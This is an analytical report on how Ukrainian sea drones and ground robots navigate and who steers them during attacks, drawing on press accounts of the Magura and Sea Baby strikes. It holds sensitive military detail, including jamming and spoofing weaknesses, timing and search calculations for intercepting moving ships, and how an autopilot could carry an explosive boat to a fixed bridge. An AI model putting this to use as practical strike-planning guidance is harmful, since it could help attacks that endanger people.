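# Navigation autonomy in Ukrainian sea drones and ground robots

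## The vehicles, the stages of a mission and the sharing of control

Ukraine fights Russia with uncrewed vehicles at sea and on land. Its sea drones are small boats that cross hundreds of kilometres of the Black Sea to reach Russian ships, ports and bridges. Its ground robots run on wheels or tracks, and since 2024 they have carried supplies, evacuated the wounded and attacked positions. People mostly drive these vehicles remotely, using a video feed and a command link, but parts of the journey can be automated. A sea drone can follow a preprogrammed course, and *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a ground robot that covered almost 20 kilometres of a route scanned in advance while its operators watched for mines and Russian drones. When a machine steers itself for most of a journey, this raises the question of who decides on the attack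 at the end.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that nobody has fielded a machine that can take a goal and work out all the rest, and that every drone, ground robot and sea drone depends on a continuous link to an operator. The first claim looks right for Ukraine's vehicles, but the second goes too far, since a boat on a programmed course can run for long stretches without anyone steering it. Most of the confusion about whether these vehicles are "autonomous" comes from failing to distinguish between needing a person at some point and needing one all the time.

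### Sea drones and ground robots

The Magura family belongs to HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, whose Group 13 operates it. Sutton (2025), in *Overview Of Ukrainian Maritime Drones (USVs) Of The Russo-Ukrainian War*, traced it to May 2022 and a team of four engineers, whose first boat was a fishing hull cut down to sit lower in the water. The best-known model, the V5, is 5.5 metres long and rises half a metre above the surface. It carries up to 320 kilograms and has a range of about 830 kilometres. The V7 is much heavier. Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Reveals Capabilities of Magura v7 Marine Drones* (2025) lists it at 7.2 metres and 3,400 kilograms, with a range of about 1,500 kilometres and a load of 650 kilograms, which is enough for a warhead together with a machine-gun turret or a pair of missiles. The newest model, the MV11, appeared in a river parade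 in Kyiv in August 2026. Sutton (2026), in *Ukrainian Magura MV11 Anti-Air Surface Drone (USV)*, put it at 12 metres and over 10 tonnes, with a load of around 2 tonnes, and it carried 18 small interceptor drones.

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) has its own family of boats, the Sea Baby. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Target and eliminate* (2024), the company behind the Magura first worked for the SBU, fell out with it over quality, specifications and money, and signed with HUR instead, after which the SBU developed boats by itself. HUR wanted a boat that could catch warships under way, while the Sea Baby became a multi-purpose craft for laying mines and striking fixed targets such as bridges. Early versions of the Sea Baby are about six metres long. SBU officials said the version shown in October 2025 has a range of 1,500 kilometres, up from 1,000, and carries up to 2,000 kilograms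 (Lukatsky and Gatopoulos, *Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone for Black Sea strike missions*, 2025).

Ground robots are harder to summarize because some 40 Ukrainian companies make about 200 models, according to *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Kuzio, 2026). Four kinds are relevant here.

Supply robots do much of the routine work. They typically carry 200 to 300 kilograms, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). The smaller Murakha-Mini carries about 230 kilograms and has a range of roughly 100 kilometres, while the larger version carries half a ton.

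Evacuation robots carry a steel capsule that the wounded soldier crawls into. Kuzio mentions one that made a round trip of about 56 kilometres in three and a half hours. An FPV drone, a small aircraft that its pilot flies through an onboard camera, hit the robot, but the soldier inside was unharmed. Some robots can be used for both supply and evacuation. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s ground robots just got much bigger*, reported a car-sized robot that carries either 1.5 tons of cargo or three casualties.

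Gun carriers have a remote weapon station, a powered mount that lets an operator aim and fire the weapon from a distance. The weapon is usually a 7.62 or 12.7 mm machine gun, and some robots carry grenade launchers. Ukrainian troops kept one gun carrier, the DevDroid TW 12.7, in a frontline position for 45 days, according to Kuzio.

One-way explosive carriers drive up to a target and detonate. The Ratel-S carries 40 kilograms of explosives under a tank or bridge, and Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade sent a robot with twelve anti-tank mines against Russian soldiers in a building.

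### From planning to return

A mission has six stages: route planning, transit, approach, target choice, strike, and return or loss. During planning, people study the target and plot a course. The commander of Group 13, known as "Thirteen", said in Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025) that his unit analyses each target in detail and equips the boat to suit it. Transit is the long journey towards the target. The approach begins when defenders have a fair chance of noticing the vehicle. For a Magura closing on a warship, this means the last few kilometres, since ships' radars rarely detect it sooner. A person or a machine then chooses the object to hit, and the strike follows. Expendable vehicles are destroyed in the strike, but a gun robot can drive back, and the SBU now describes the Sea Baby as reusable.

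The stages do not always come in that order, and the timing of target choice varies the most. On the night of 14 February 2024, a group of Maguras set out after one target and sank another, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov*. A HUR general with the alias "Borets" told Ukrainska Pravda that the boats were hunting a convoy, which got under way a few hours before the boats arrived. Thirteen, speaking almost two years later, recalled that fresh intelligence showed a ship heading straight for the Maguras and that operators quickly redirected them. Both men are HUR officers, so their accounts are not independent, but they agree that people chose the final target when the boats were already at sea. A course programmed on shore would have taken the boats to a place that the convoy had left.

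In supply and evacuation missions, a delivery or pick-up replaces the target and the strike. The same robot can do both supply and combat work. The Vepryk, one of the robots in Kuzio's survey, hauls cargo, evacuates casualties, lays mines and gives fire support. The task at the destination can change from one trip to the next while the driving stays the same.

### Five ways to divide the work

Remote control means a person steers continuously. The operators who sank the *Tsezar Kunikov* sat in Kyiv, over a thousand kilometres from the ship, with two computers, a control panel and a chair comfortable enough for a shift of a day or two. Sea Baby crews work from a van full of screens. In April 2026, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* found that ground robots were still mostly under remote control.

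With waypoint navigation, a person sets a series of positions and the vehicle steers itself from one to the next, using satellite navigation or a substitute. In the Magura's early days, its engineers tried to impress HUR by steering a boat by hand around a reservoir near Kyiv so that its track spelled out an obscene message to a Russian warship. This took about three hours and left one of them with sore fingers. An autopilot with a list of waypoints could have drawn the same letters, and the track alone would not have shown which method was used. Real missions combine the two. A Group 13 pilot told Ataman, Pleitgen and Tarasova-Markina (2024), in *A Ukrainian pilot outlines how drones powered by jet skis*, that crews can pre-programme the long crossings, but that a pilot monitors the boat throughout and often steers the final run by hand.

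Target recognition is software that finds or classifies objects in a camera image. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that the company DevDroid has added it to its ground robots, where several cameras, one of them thermal, help an operator notice soldiers at longer range. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that the distance at which such software works in aerial drones has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat. Recognition only marks an object on a screen and does not itself move the vehicle or fire a weapon, so much depends on how the detection is then used.

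The next stage can be terminal guidance, software that steers the vehicle or weapon onto the target in the last stretch. The clearest examples are again aerial drones. In Ukrainian ones it covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported, and only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Kyiv ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance. A person still has to identify the target first, according to *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, a study from the Institute for the Study of War. Terminal guidance is appealing because jamming no longer ruins the attack, but this makes it most useful when the link is dead and nobody can call the drone off.

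Finally, lost-link behaviour is what a vehicle does, under a setting that people chose beforehand, when it loses contact with its operator. A ground robot might stop where it is, or drive back the way it came until the radio works again. Sea drones had this problem as early as May 2023, when a group of Maguras lost contact about a hundred metres from the Russian spy ship *Ivan Khurs*. Borets recalled that the operators could neither see nor steer, that the ship's crew began to beat off the attack, and that the chase went on for hours after the connection came back. His account does not suggest that the boats could have completed the attack without their operators.

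### Four questions about an attack

These methods combine so freely that a single label for the whole vehicle tells a reader very little. Four questions about the attack itself do better:

1. Who chose the target?
2. Who steers in the last stretch?
3. Who releases the weapon?
4. Can a person still stop it?

On the kind of mission that the Group 13 pilot described, the autopilot may have handled most of a one-way Magura's crossing, but where a pilot takes over for the final run, the answer to the first two questions is a person. The third question, about releasing the weapon, fits this boat less well because the boat is itself the weapon, and steering it into a hull is nearly the same as releasing it. The two can still be separate actions. When a barge or an old ship blocks the way, Thirteen explained, the operator commands the leading boat to detonate and clear a path for the others. As for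 stopping the boat, the naval expert Pavlo Lakiychuk told The Kyiv Independent that a sea drone stays under its operator's direct control until impact.

A Magura V7 armed with heat-seeking missiles has to turn its whole hull to aim them, because the launch rails do not swivel sideways. Militarnyi describes no automatic target selection or firing, so up to the launch this boat appears no more autonomous than the one-way boat that crossed half the Black Sea on autopilot. A person picks the target, but after the launch the missile's infrared seeker steers it and the operator can no longer control or stop it, a point Lakiychuk makes about missiles in general. The seeker is Cold War technology, and few people would call the boat autonomous for carrying it. On the second and fourth questions, however, the missile boat leaves less to a person than the one-way boat does.

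A legal definition of an autonomous weapon may draw the line elsewhere. The four questions only sort out what happened.

### How far to trust the sources

Almost everything public about these vehicles comes from people with a stake in them, and the stakes differ.

Manufacturers' figures tend to be high. At the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris in June 2024, Ukrainian officials gave ESD (2024), a defence magazine, a brochure that listed a range of 960 kilometres and a burst speed of 101 kilometres an hour for the Magura V5. Savage (2024), in *Eurosatory 2024*, reported a range of 450 nautical miles, about 830 kilometres, from the same fair, and Sutton gives a top speed of 42 knots, or 78 kilometres an hour. A gap of 15 to 30 per cent is tolerable for a range or a speed, but it is harder to discount a word like "automatic" in a list of navigation methods. The word shows at most that the function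 exists, not whether a crew used it on a given night.

Statements by the services are fairly dependable on which agency carried out an attack, less so on results, and often vague on control. HUR and the SBU compete hard, and Ukrainska Pravda found that official press releases about the attacks on Novorossiysk left out HUR's part. Descriptions of the software also vary. In an English announcement, the SBU credited one Sea Baby gun mount with "auto-capture and target recognition" (SSU, 2025). An SBU general told the Associated Press that it was AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting, and the AP report opened with boats that use artificial intelligence for targeting. None of these descriptions makes clear whether a person fires the gun.

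Strike videos are good evidence that a strike happened, but they are nearly useless for determining whether a person or an autopilot was steering, because the view from the bow looks the same either way. AOL's *How we blew up Russia’s Kerch bridge* describes the pilot's view from a Sea Baby, which the SBU released after the attack on the bridge. The footage ends at impact, and the SBU chooses which clip to release and where it starts. Ataman and colleagues had footage of the attack on the missile ship *Ivanovets* but still could not confirm which vessel the boats had struck, or when.

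Soldiers' accounts are the best source on who controlled the vehicles, but they deserve more trust on procedure than on whether an attack succeeded. Borets called the *Ivan Khurs* attack HUR's first successful strike, but Sutton lists it as unsuccessful. Russian reports need the same care. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* described 28 armed robots in a single attack in November 2026, but the number came from Russians, who had reasons to make the assault sound large.

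Mission counts look like the hardest evidence, and they are fairly reliable for what they measure. Ukrainian units log supply and evacuation trips in DELTA, the military's battlefield information system, and specialists from Brave1, the government's defence-technology platform, verify them. The total for October 2026 was 31,398, according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). Totals for earlier months change slightly as checking continues. July's was 19,969 in the August report by LB.ua (2026), 19,940 in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) and 19,935 by November. These revisions are small enough to look like routine corrections. The incentive to log missions is a bigger concern, because units earn points for each one and can exchange them for new robots and drones, according to Ukrinform's *Ground-based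 robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* (2026). Some of the growth may therefore come from units that have learned to log every trip.

Tallies of enemy losses are less reliable. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, compares that figure with the Ukrainian General Staff's count of 3,213 for the whole period since 2022. Brave1 checks the monthly mission totals, but they do not separate trips that a person steered from trips that software steered.

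## How a sea drone crosses the Black Sea

The best evidence on who steers a sea drone comes from the crews. Thirteen, the commander of Group 13, told reporters in the spring of 2024 that the boats run on autopilot for most of a combat mission and that his operators take direct control in the attack phase, according to NV's *How Ukrainian naval drones force Russian fleet to abandon Crimea* (2024). Most other accounts are consistent with this, though a few describe a larger role for the software. How much the crew has to do depends on how well the autopilot holds a route and whether the link to the boat stays up.

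### Holding a route

After the crew enters the waypoints, the autopilot draws a line to the next one and works out the heading along it. It keeps comparing this heading with the boat's actual heading and turns the rudder or water jet to correct any difference. Wind and current can still push the boat sideways while the bow points the right way, so the autopilot also compares the boat's position with the line. If the boat has drifted left, the autopilot steers slightly right until the boat is back on the line. When the boat is close enough to the waypoint, the autopilot moves on to the next one.

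These are ordinary functions. The defence publisher Janes lists line following, holding position and staying inside a boundary among the control modes of the C-Enduro, another uncrewed boat. The Magura's makers have not published their exact method, but any boat that follows waypoints has to do something similar.

A boat that has lost its position can steer only by its heading, so it can't correct for sideways drift. A steady compass error of 1 degree would put it about 1.75 km off course after 100 km (100 × tan 1°) and 7 km off after 400 km. A current of half a knot across the course would move it about 9 km sideways in ten hours, even with a perfect compass. A boat that gets regular position fixes can correct both errors as they arise, so the source of those fixes matters more than the autopilot.

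### Satellites, inertial sensors and cameras

Descriptions of the Magura V5 usually list its navigation methods as "automatic GNSS, inertial, visual", where GNSS means global navigation satellite systems, such as the American GPS. The naval expert Volodymyr Zablotskyi says the V5 has all three. However, the wording goes back to a description of an older boat in *Join the formation of the world's first Naval Fleet of Drones*, a November 2022 appeal by the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, UNITED24, for donations towards a fleet of 100 boats. That boat was as long as the V5 but carried 200 kilograms instead of 320, and Sutton (2024), in *Overview Of Maritime Drones (USVs) Of The Russo-Ukrainian War, 2022-24*, lists it as the Magura V3. The V5 specifications in Naval News' *Ukraine's Magura V5 USV on the stage at DSEI 2023* (2023) give the speed, range and radio link but no navigation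 method. HUR had little reason to remove methods that worked, so the V5 probably has all three.

A sea drone probably navigates mainly by satellite in open water. Its receiver times the signals from several satellites to compute a position that is normally accurate to a few metres, and the error does not grow as the boat travels. But the signals are very faint when they reach the sea, so a jammer can drown them out and leave the boat without a position. Spoofing, the transmission of fake signals, can be worse because the autopilot may follow the wrong course without raising an alarm.

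An inertial system needs no outside signal. It tracks position by measuring acceleration and rotation and adding them up from a known starting point. A small error in the measured acceleration becomes an error in speed, which becomes a growing error in position. The error depends more on time than on distance, so hours of waiting add as much error as hours of cruising. Inertial navigation can guide a boat through a patch of jamming, and a sudden disagreement between the inertial and satellite positions can reveal spoofing. The systems on submarines and airliners stay accurate for hours, but they are expensive, and UNITED24 priced its whole package, including the boat and control station, at $250,000. For a boat that may make only one trip, a cheaper system that loses accuracy faster seems more likely.

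"Visual" is the vaguest entry on the list. It could mean software that matches the coastline with stored images, or an operator who recognises a headland on the video. DroneDJ's *Ukraine launches critical naval drone fleet crowdfunding campaign* (2022) presented the inertial and visual methods together as options for places where GPS does not work. In either case the camera sits close to the water. From one metre up, the horizon is about 3.6 km away, and a two-metre wave, the most that the V5 can handle according to Militarnyi, can hide it completely. In the middle of the crossing the camera shows only water. The picture becomes useful near a coast or a bridge, which is also where a boat is most likely to need it, since the Russians use electronic warfare to protect their facilities, as Thirteen told Ukrainska Pravda.

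### Ten hours of travel, two days at the console

UNITED24 listed its boat's operational radius as 400 km. The V5 cruises at 22 knots, or about 41 km/h, so a 400 km crossing takes about 9.8 hours. At its top speed of 78 km/h, the crossing would take just over five hours, but crews save that speed for the end. Kyiv Independent's *Who needs warships when you’ve got drones?* (2024) describes boats that cruise at around 20 knots to save fuel and accelerate to 40 knots when they have a target.

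Operators describe shifts much longer than ten hours. Borets, the HUR general, spoke of a day or two in the chair, and NV reported that the hunt for the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov* in March 2024 lasted almost two days. BBC's *Ukraine war* reports that hunts can last for days and operators have to stay focused throughout. Thirteen said he finishes work "as exhausted as a squeezed lemon".

Most of the difference is probably time spent waiting. A warship at 15 knots covers about 270 km in the 9.8 hours that a Magura needs for its crossing, so the ship's position at launch is little use by the time the boat arrives. The boats have to get into the area, wait for news that a ship has left port, and then intercept it. The published endurance figures fit this explanation. UNITED24 listed 60 hours for its boat, but at the V5's cruising speed it would cover its full 800 km range in less than 20 hours.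 A boat that stays out for 60 hours must therefore drift or idle for much of that time, and someone has to monitor it while it waits.

The attack on the spy ship *Ivan Khurs* in May 2023 was shorter. The boats travelled more than 500 km, or about 12 hours of cruising. Borets recalled that the boats caught up with the ship at half past midnight and were still under fire at around seven in the morning. Even if the autopilot had steered all the way out, and so for most of the mission, the crew would still have had to steer through six and a half hours of pursuit, about a third of the total.

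The accounts of long shifts and of autopilot crossings are compatible if operating a boat includes watching it, as it did in the Group 13 pilot's account to CNN. It is less clear how operators keep watch for two days. Nobody stays alert that long, so they presumably take turns or rest while the autopilot holds the course, but neither Borets nor Thirteen described how they share the work.

### Where the accounts differ

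In November 2022, when the boats were new, outsiders could only guess how they were controlled. TWZ's *Ukraine’s Shadowy Kamikaze Drone Boats Officially Break Cover* considered a "handoff", in which the boat steers itself across and an operator takes over when it matters. It also considered whether people steered the boats by satellite throughout, which TWZ thought would be a major achievement. Thirteen's 2024 description is close to the handoff, but the satellite link also works during the crossing, so the operator can take over long before the target comes into view.

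Having a joystick means that a person can steer a sea drone, but it doesn't show how many hours they spend doing so. Some later reports make it sound as if people do all the steering. The Independent's *Sea drones are forcing Russia to retreat* (2025), for example, describes operators controlling both the V5 and the V7 remotely from suitcase-sized consoles with joysticks, screens and safety switches.

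Other reports credit the software with much more. Root Nation's *Weapons of Ukrainian Victory* says the V5 can change its route around obstacles and return to base by itself if it loses contact. The article cites unnamed sources for its claims about artificial intelligence, and it seems to merge data for two models, since it gives the boat payloads of both 200 and 320 kilograms. *Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says groups of three to five Maguras surround a ship autonomously while people only trigger the explosion, but the operators say they steer the attack themselves. The summary also gives the Sea Baby a range of 60 miles, whereas Sutton puts it at 1,000 km. Thirteen is a better source than either, although an intelligence officer could have reasons to play down what his boats can do alone.

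Software most likely steers the Magura for most of the distance, while people steer the end and any stretch where the plan changes. The split must vary a good deal by mission, since a boat heading for a bridge can follow its waypoints nearly all the way, but one hunting a moving ship for two days needs new instructions again and again. There seems to be no comparable account for the Sea Baby. Newsday (2025) describes the boats as remotely operated but does not explain what their crews do during the long crossing.

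### The link to the operator

Watching a boat from Kyiv requires live video, which needs a fast connection. Sutton argues that Ukraine's sea drones were possible only because of real-time, two-way satellite communication. It let the developers keep a person in control, so they could field the boats sooner and redirect them as targets changed. He expected automation to make this less necessary eventually, but not soon.

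The first prototype, in June 2022, had only one communication channel, through SpaceX's satellite internet network Starlink, according to Ukrainska Pravda. One fault could therefore cut off the operators completely. The first mission failed that September because Starlink did not work off Crimea. By November, UNITED24 was advertising backup communication modules and up to three HD video streams. The Magura's developers spent the following winter, when the Black Sea is too rough for much testing, trying to reduce the drone's reliance on Starlink. In May 2023, the connection still dropped repeatedly on the way to the *Ivan Khurs*. By early 2024, nearly every communication and control function had a backup that came on when the main channel failed.

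The V5's specifications list two kinds of link, satellite communication and a mesh radio with an airborne relay. In a mesh network each radio can pass on traffic for the others, so a boat that cannot reach the operator directly may do so through a neighbour. These radios normally need a nearly clear line of sight, and an antenna one metre above the sea soon drops below the horizon. A relay aircraft extends the range, since its radio horizon from 3,000 metres up is about 225 km away. That is too short for a 400 km crossing unless the aircraft follows the boats or another one takes over, so satellites are probably the normal link at long range. Savage names Starlink as an example.

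Later boats have several satellite connections at once. According to the Kyiv Independent, sea drones are harder to cut off than small aerial drones because they have room for equipment that uses more than one Starlink channel. On the improved Sea Baby that the SBU revealed in March 2024, Sutton identified both a Starlink antenna and a larger one from the American company Kymeta. A second Starlink terminal helps if gunfire or a wave breaks the first, but neither works where SpaceX provides no service. A connection through a different satellite network can help in both cases. Root Nation also lists a mobile-phone router on the V5 that works up to 40 km from shore. This is plausible, but the article is a weak source.

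The boats are still not immune to jamming. Thirteen admitted to the BBC that Russian systems can jam the signal, but claimed that the boats can overcome it and declined to elaborate. The Kyiv Independent heard that some Russian equipment can block Starlink, but could not fully confirm it.

Losing this link has quite different consequences from losing satellite navigation, though reports often conflate the two. Without GPS, an operator can still use the link to steer by compass and camera. If only the link fails, the autopilot may be able to continue along its waypoints, depending on its settings, but nobody can see where the boat is going or change its course.

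### Newer boats go further, with few details on navigation

Someone has to watch the boat for longer when it travels farther. Militarnyi gives the Magura V7 a cruising speed of 23 knots and a range of 800 nautical miles, or about 35 hours of travel. TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At Ukraine’s AIM-9 Sidewinder-Toting Magura-7 Drone Boat* gives a much lower range of 540 nautical miles, based on a HUR video, which would take less than 24 hours at the same speed. The two figures may refer to different loads. The developers said that the V7 can operate for at least 48 hours, or up to seven days with a generator. They described a multi-channel satellite link like that of the earlier boats, and Militarnyi's report from the presentation mentions no new navigation method.

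In September 2025 an updated boat, the V7.2, took part in the NATO exercise REPMUS with a navigation radar on its mast and its camera mounted higher, according to Militarnyi's *Magura Naval Drone Becomes Carrier for Interceptor Drones* (2026). Raising a camera from one metre to two extends its horizon only from about 3.6 to 5 km. The radar helps more, because it can measure the distance to a coastline in darkness or fog, which gives the boat or its operator a position without satellite navigation. In ON&T's *TAKE 5*, the marine technology company Hefring Marine named radar-based positioning and inertial navigation among the things that autonomous boats need where GPS is unavailable. Hefring is a vendor, but its reasoning is sound because the two methods fail for different reasons.

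Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Presents Magura W6P Reconnaissance Naval Drone* compares a similar radar on a sister boat with a series that detects ships at 20 to 30 km and small boats at about 7 km. The low antenna probably shortens these distances. The radar's transmissions can also reveal the boat. It is unclear whether the V7.2's radar feeds the autopilot or only gives the operator another picture.

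Even less is public about the newest Magura. Its maker, UFORCE, calls it the MV11, while *Wild Hornets' Sting interceptors integrated with MAGURA V11* (Rozouvan, 2026) uses the name V11. *UFORCE unveils largest MAGURA maritime drone* (LB.ua, 2026) reports UFORCE's claim that the boat can operate "autonomously for up to seven days", but the published figures cover only load and endurance, not navigation. A carrier that stays out for a week probably holds position for much of that time, and its operators will certainly need to work in shifts.

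The SSU said the 2025 Sea Baby has "a modern navigation system" but did not name a method. Militarnyi's *SSU Presents New Generation of Sea Baby Naval Drones* (2025) called the system "advanced", which may only be a different translation. OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Enabled Sea Drones in Black Sea Attacks* (2025), an AI-generated database entry, said the boat had "AI-assisted targeting and navigation systems". The SSU had mentioned automatic recognition only for the machine-gun mount, so the claim about AI navigation seems to have come from retelling. The SSU does have good reason to improve the navigation, because the uncorrected 1-degree error described earlier comes to 26 km over the boat's full range of 1,500 km.

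### What "autonomous" means for these boats

Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy", which in naval usage means endurance, the time a vessel can stay out without new supplies. A submarine with a full crew has autonomy in this sense. In a table for its 2022 boat, UNITED24 listed "Autonomy up to 60 hours" between the range and the combat load. DroneDJ reported that the "remote-controlled vessels are autonomous for up to 60 hours", which sounds contradictory but is correct if autonomy means endurance. Root Nation put the same 60 hours in its section on computer control and called it "complete autonomy". UNITED24 also described the control station on shore, where the operators work, as autonomous.

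The MV11's seven-day figure probably also refers to endurance. Biggs (2026), in *Ukraine’s Uforce unveils a heavy-duty unmanned surface vessel for naval logistics*, wrote only that the boat can remain at sea for that long. Shephard Media's *Ukraine’s new long-range 12m autonomous vessel can deploy other drones* (2026) calls the boat autonomous, but nothing UFORCE has published about its steering supports claiming more autonomy for it than for the older Maguras.

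In steering, a Magura travelling between waypoints is about as autonomous as a yacht on autopilot. Ships have had automatic steering since the 1920s. *The AI Autopilot That Watches Every Direction at Once* (Schmidt, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that leisure sailors can now buy, which its maker trained over thousands of hours on the water to handle wind, tide and current. Following a list of positions across open sea is less demanding, and calling it autonomy makes the boats sound more independent than they are.

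Whether anyone is watching matters much more. An operator with a working link can notice a civilian ship ahead, check the boat's progress against the plan and redirect the boat, as Group 13 did on the night it sank the *Tsezar Kunikov*. An unwatched autopilot continues to its last waypoint even if something has moved there in the meantime. The software can be the same in both cases, and a boat can become unwatched mid-crossing if the link drops or a tired operator stops paying attention.

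Watching also has limits, because open water looks the same two kilometres off course. An operator who sees a spoofed position on the chart may have no reason to doubt it until land or a ship appears where there should be none.

In the December 2025 interview that The Independent published, Thirteen said that the search for targets was already "part operator, part AI", and that in future a drone would look for a target independently after launch. The boat would then choose where to go during the crossing, which a waypoint autopilot does not do.

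## How sea drones strike ships and fixed targets

Group 13 sank three Russian warships in just under five weeks in early 2024: the missile ship *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* and the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov*. In all three attacks, people almost certainly steered the boats into the ship. There is much less evidence about how the boats were steered in later strikes on oil tankers and in the June 2025 attack on the Crimean Bridge. Because the bridge does not move, a boat that can only follow waypoints could in principle reach it without a pilot.

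### Three warships in five weeks

The *Ivanovets* was patrolling Donuzlav, a lake on the Crimean coast with an outlet to the sea, when the Maguras attacked on the night of 31 January. The Group 13 pilot who spoke to CNN said his unit used ten boats and six hit, but in the video Ataman and colleagues could make out at least two boats striking the side of a ship, and later what looked like its bow sticking out of the water. Russian rounds hit the sea around the boats as they closed in. According to Defense One (2024), the operators dodged this fire, countered the ship's evasive manoeuvres and aimed for specific parts of the hull. The pilot compared the work to a jeweller's, since a slightly clumsy squeeze of the controls can be enough to lose the boat.

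The number of boats is less clear for the *Tsezar Kunikov*, which sank near Alupka on 14 February. Neither Borets nor Thirteen told Ukrainska Pravda how many took part. Novikov (2024) reported in *Ukraine military says it used sea drones to sink Russian landing ship* that the intelligence firm Ambrey saw at least three in HUR's heavily edited video and thought the ship had probably sunk after listing to port. The Kremlin declined to comment. The Russian military said only that it had downed six Ukrainian drones over the Black Sea that night, which sounds more like aircraft than boats.

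Group 13 redirected these boats while they were at sea, so people clearly chose the target. The redirection doesn't show whether a person steered the final approach, because an operator could have sent the autopilot a new waypoint and left it to steer. But Ukrainska Pravda reported that the ship's crew manoeuvred for a long time to keep the boats away. A boat heading for a fixed point would have missed the moving ship.

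The *Sergey Kotov* was the hardest of the three to sink. Group 13 damaged it twice in 2023 before sinking it on the third attempt, in the Kerch Strait on 5 March 2024. Published counts of the boats involved differ. NV reported that eight Maguras attacked, and that three were damaged and the rest hit. Thirteen later said in a briefing, according to Ukrainska Pravda, that five boats immobilised the ship and then sank it. The two versions agree if the later one counts only the boats that hit. Russian aircraft later found and destroyed the three damaged boats.

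The ship tried to escape by weaving between civilian vessels. "One moment, you're staring at its stern," Thirteen recalled, and a few seconds later it had turned 90 degrees. This chase is the best evidence of human steering in any of the three attacks. Either people or the drones had to keep telling the warship apart from the merchant ships around it, at night, while it changed course. In a December 2025 interview, also carried in The Hill's *As sea drones force Russia to retreat* (2025), Thirteen still described a drone that can distinguish civilian vessels from military ones by itself as something for the future. People must therefore have identified the ship in March 2024, unless he was hiding what the boats could do.

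The control case that Thirteen showed the BBC fits this account, as it has a red switch for "manual detonation". He also explained that when Russian gunners fire tracer rounds at night to help them aim, the glowing rounds show his operators where the fire is coming from and which way to turn.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one man, which weakens it. CNN identified its pilot by the call sign "13", so he is probably the commander who later spoke to the BBC, NV, the Associated Press and Ukrainska Pravda. All five outlets may therefore be relying on a single witness. Borets is a second witness, but he comes from the same service.

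### What "often" leaves open

CNN reported that pilots "often" steer the final run by hand, which implies exceptions, but the article describes none. "Often" is CNN's paraphrase, so it may reflect the reporter's caution more than anything the pilot said. Thirteen's account to NV a few months later has no such qualification.

A sea drone could hit a ship without a pilot steering it until impact and still have little autonomy. The pilot could point the boat at an anchored ship and let the autopilot hold the heading, or the boat could lose its link in the last few seconds and hit the ship anyway. Terminal guidance, in which the boat tracks the target and steers itself into it, would be a more significant departure from pilot control.

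The Maguras do not seem to have had terminal guidance in May 2023, when a lost link stalled the attack on the *Ivan Khurs* about a hundred metres from the ship. At top speed a Magura covers that distance in less than five seconds, so even a crude version could have finished the attack. HUR could have added such software by early 2024 and would have had good reason to keep it secret, but the three sinkings, as its officers describe them, were possible without it.

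Video of a sea drone swerving on its way to a ship does little to show whether a pilot is steering or the boat is following a programmed zigzag. At a demonstration for CNN, a Magura made tight turns at speed on autopilot. An ordinary autopilot cannot, however, detect that the ship has turned.

### Finding a ship that moves

When the target is a moving ship, the journey and the attack are separate tasks. Even at 10 knots (18.5 km/h), a ship can travel about 180 km during a Magura's 9.8-hour crossing. If the drone's crew knows only where the ship was at launch, the ship could be anywhere within 180 km of that point when the drone arrives. That is an area of roughly 100,000 square kilometres, nearly a quarter of the Black Sea.

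The boat is poorly suited to searching such an area. On a clear day, a camera one metre above the water could see the top of a 25-metre mast about 21 km away, so the boat could search a strip roughly 40 km wide. At cruising speed it would need around 60 hours to cover the whole circle, but the V5 has fuel for only about 20, and the ship would keep moving during the search. At night or in a swell, the camera would see much less.

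If a position report is only an hour old, the ship is within 18.5 km of the reported point, and the boat has a fair chance of spotting it straight away. Finding a ship therefore depends mostly on fresh intelligence from outside the boat. Thirteen told NV that his unit gets data on enemy ships from various sources.

The *Ivanovets* was an easier case because it was patrolling an enclosed lake. Ukrainska Pravda called the attack an ambush, which suggests that Group 13 knew roughly where the ship would be. But waypoints could only have brought the boats into the lake. Someone then had to find the ship and identify it as the target.

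The last stretch is short by comparison. If the final run starts 5 km from the ship (an assumed distance, since crews have not published one), a boat at 78 km/h covers it in just under 4 minutes. A ship doing 10 knots moves about 1.2 km in that time, so a boat that aimed at the ship's position at the start of the run would miss by several ship's lengths. A sharp turn like the *Sergey Kotov*'s would also throw off a prediction that allowed for the ship's movement. The boat needs corrections nearly all the way in, from a person or from software that can detect the ship.

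Those four minutes are less than 1 per cent of the crossing, so a report that a boat "steered itself for 99 per cent of the mission" could be accurate whether a person controlled the whole attack or none of it.

The speed of the final run also leaves the operator little chance to change course in the last few seconds, even though they keep control until impact. At 78 km/h, the boat travels about 22 metres every second. An operator who sees from 100 metres away that the ship ahead is the wrong one has under five seconds to react and turn the boat, and the satellite link uses up some of that time.

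### A bridge stays where it is

A bridge's position is public and does not change, so the last waypoint can be the target itself. The boat does not have to search for the target, recognise it or correct for a turn, as it would with a moving ship. The person who enters the last waypoint chooses the target, and the boat only has to navigate to it.

In principle, then, an ordinary autopilot could deliver an explosive boat to a bridge. A human would still decide to strike, but at launch, perhaps ten hours or more before the explosion. Cruise missiles have worked in much the same way for decades. The drawback is that operators must rely on what they knew at launch. They can check whether a passenger train is crossing the bridge when the boat arrives only if they still have a working link, which would also let them steer the boat.

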